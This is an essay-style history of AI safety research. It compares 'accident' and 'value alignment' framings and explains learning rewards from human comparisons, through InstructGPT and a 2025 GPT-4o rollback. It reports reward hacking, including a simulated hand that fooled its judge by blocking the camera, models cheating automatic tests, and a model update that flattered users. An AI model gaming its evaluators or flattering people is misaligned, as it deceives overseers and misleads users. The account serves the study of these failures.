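The Berkeley robot needs no cap because it can learn from its owner's complaint about the carpet. But if its designers left "clean floor" off the list of possible preferences, no complaint will lead it to the right goal. Carey found this gap in the off-switch game. So in both designs the engineer must already know something about what the owner wants. The accident framing uses this knowledge to patch one reward, and the Berkeley framing uses it to list the possible rewards. A longer list is harder to get wrong than a single number, but a patch is much easier to test.

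MIRI's researchers would also have distrusted the patch because closing one loophole doesn't stop a machine from looking for others. Amodei and colleagues took that danger seriously too. One of their suggestions was "variable indifference", which would let an agent pursue reward without trying to change its reward function or manipulate people. This is close to the utility indifference that Armstrong devised for the shutdown problem, and Amodei and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how to achieve it either.

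### Faults that only one framing covers

A robot can have exactly the right objective and still put a wet mop in a socket if it doesn't know what happens when water meets electricity. Solving the value alignment problem would not prevent this. In the Berkeley game, both players know the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the only thing the robot doesn't know is its partner's preferences. Safe exploration is the problem of a robot that doesn't know what its actions will lead to.

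Distributional shift divides less neatly between the two framings. The 2015 priorities and Soares, in his story about tanks, discussed it mainly because a machine might misapply a concept that its goal depends on. "Concrete Problems" also covers cases where the goal is clear, such as a speech recogniser that misrecognises accented speech.

The accident framing also has a gap. All three of its classes of failure assume that a correct objective exists, so it leaves out people who don't know what they want. Suppose a robot clearing a flat finds letters that the owner's late husband had asked her to burn, and she can't decide whether she should. Asking her more often or designing a better reward won't help. Soares, by contrast, discussed cases like hers.

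The accident framing also leaves out conflict between people. If the owner sends the robot to vacuum the landing at five in the morning, knowing that it will wake the baby next door, the result is harmful but expected, so it isn't an accident. The problem is whose values the robot serves. The agendas that spoke of values mostly postponed that question, but their vocabulary made it hard to miss, as the Slate writer's attack on Russell showed. "Concrete Problems" said that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but did not discuss side effects that some people like and others don't.

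### Objections to "accident"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of New York University's AI Now Institute, tested the vocabulary of accidents against real incidents. Raji and Dobbe found that this vocabulary captured a range of the problems that arise when organisations deploy AI, but concluded that a fuller understanding needs a "socio-technical" framing that includes people and institutions as well as software.

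The photo software shows why this might matter. Amodei explained it to Conn's listeners as distributional shift. Most of the people in the training pictures were white, and the system should have noticed that it was looking at something unfamiliar. That is a reasonable diagnosis of the software. Now suppose, to take invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the photographs show people from one group, and that the system mislabels 20 per cent of these and 0.6 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is

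$$0.02 \times 20\% + 0.98 \times 0.6\% \approx 1\%$$

A company that looks only at the average will see a 1 per cent error rate and launch. Nobody intended to insult anyone, so the result counts as an accident. But people chose the training pictures and chose to check the average rather than each group. Calling the result an accident draws attention to the last step, where the software surprised its makers, and away from the choices that determined which groups' errors would go unnoticed. Baum raised a related legal difficulty. It seems harsh to hold programmers liable as if they meant the harm, yet they build systems that are almost bound to behave unpredictably.

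Amodei and colleagues had a partial reply. They named fairness as a separate subject that deserved urgent work, and Amodei told Baum that he was interested in it himself and that researchers have to specialise. The need to specialise justifies leaving some subjects to other people, but it is a weaker defence of treating the designer's intention as the standard, since the people harmed usually had no part in forming that intention. The abstraction is still useful because a researcher can put a vase in a simulated room and publish a result that others can check, which is much harder to do with a company's decision to launch.

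### Objections to "values"

Critics of the vocabulary of values thought it vague or premature. Some of the texts were vague. An engineer could not compute anything from Russell's "values of the human race" or the open letter's "what we want them to do". But the Berkeley game has exact definitions and theorems, and is in that respect more precise than almost anything in "Concrete Problems". It lacked an experiment on a realistic system, and Amodei's objection makes most sense as a fair demand for one.

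The complaint that the work was premature is harder to judge. Conn answered Ng's comparison that it would be strange to refuse to deal with overpopulation now if doing so prevented it later, though she allowed that planning ahead has drawbacks. The answer depends largely on which kind of value learning the critic means. Christiano's doubts about ambitious value learning have held up, and nobody has produced a method for it, but narrow value learning was ready for experiments within a year.

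The two vocabularies were already converging. OpenAI's post *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described the paper as about systems that "operate as intended", and when MIRI published Taylor's talk on its machine-learning agenda, it asked how to make AI systems "robustly act as intended". The 2018 agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* drew on Russell, Soares, Taylor and "Concrete Problems", and defined its subject as getting agents to behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, listed "Alignment" as one of four problems ready for research; Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems".

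### Learning a reward from comparisons

Amodei had told Baum that he and his colleagues would follow their agenda with work on real systems. In June 2017 he and Christiano, with Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, set out to train an agent on a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

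The agent begins by acting more or less at random. The system shows a person two video clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and asks which is better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment a score that would explain the answers. If the scores in clip *A* add up to *r*(*A*), and those in clip *B* to *r*(*B*), the model assumes that the person prefers *A* with probability

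$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the predictor scores clip *A* at 2 and clip *B* at 1, the predicted chance that she chooses *A* is about 73 per cent. If she chooses *B*, training raises the score of what happened in *B* and lowers the score of what happened in *A*. Meanwhile, the agent learns through ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour and new clips to compare.

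People sometimes press the wrong button. With scores of 10 and 0, the formula gives a choice of *B* a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would change the predictor a lot. The researchers therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predictor never gives either answer less than a 5 per cent chance. They also trained several predictors at once and asked about the clips on which these disagreed most, to avoid wasting questions.

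They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On standard simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to agents that received the true reward, at least when a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. Human judges were somewhat less efficient on most tasks. Atari games needed about 5,500 human comparisons and gave mixed results. In some games the agent lagged well behind one that saw the score, but in the driving game Enduro it did better, because people rewarded it for getting close to other cars before it had learned to pass them. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

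The method came almost directly from the pages on scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems", which had already proposed a learned reward predictor and tests on Atari games. The idea that a machine should learn its objective from people came from the work on values. The paper presenting the method refers in its introduction to the worry that machines' objectives may not match human values, and cites Bostrom and Russell alongside "Concrete Problems". Comparisons have an advantage over the demonstrations that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs, because people can recognise behaviour they can't perform themselves, such as a backflip.

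The system lacks two features of the Berkeley game. The human only judges and cannot teach. Although the system uses its uncertainty to choose questions, the agent itself maximises the predicted score, so it has no reason to hold back when the prediction is doubtful. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object but instead put itself between the object and the camera, so that the judge thought it was grasping. This is reward hacking by the 2016 definition, and the same failure as in Taylor's example of a robot that holds a photograph of a sandwich up to the lens. The researchers then added lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

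Language models made learning from human preferences important. In 2022 Long Ouyang, whose 2015 grant had been for programs that understand what a user means, led the OpenAI team that trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and his colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of about 40 contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, not with human values in any broader sense.

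In 2025 and 2026 developers still train reward models on comparisons, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or rude. Often another AI model makes the comparison, following written principles. For mathematics and code, developers rely more on automatic tests, which are cheaper but which models can cheat in different ways. Comparisons also reflect the weaknesses of the people who make them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a few days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.
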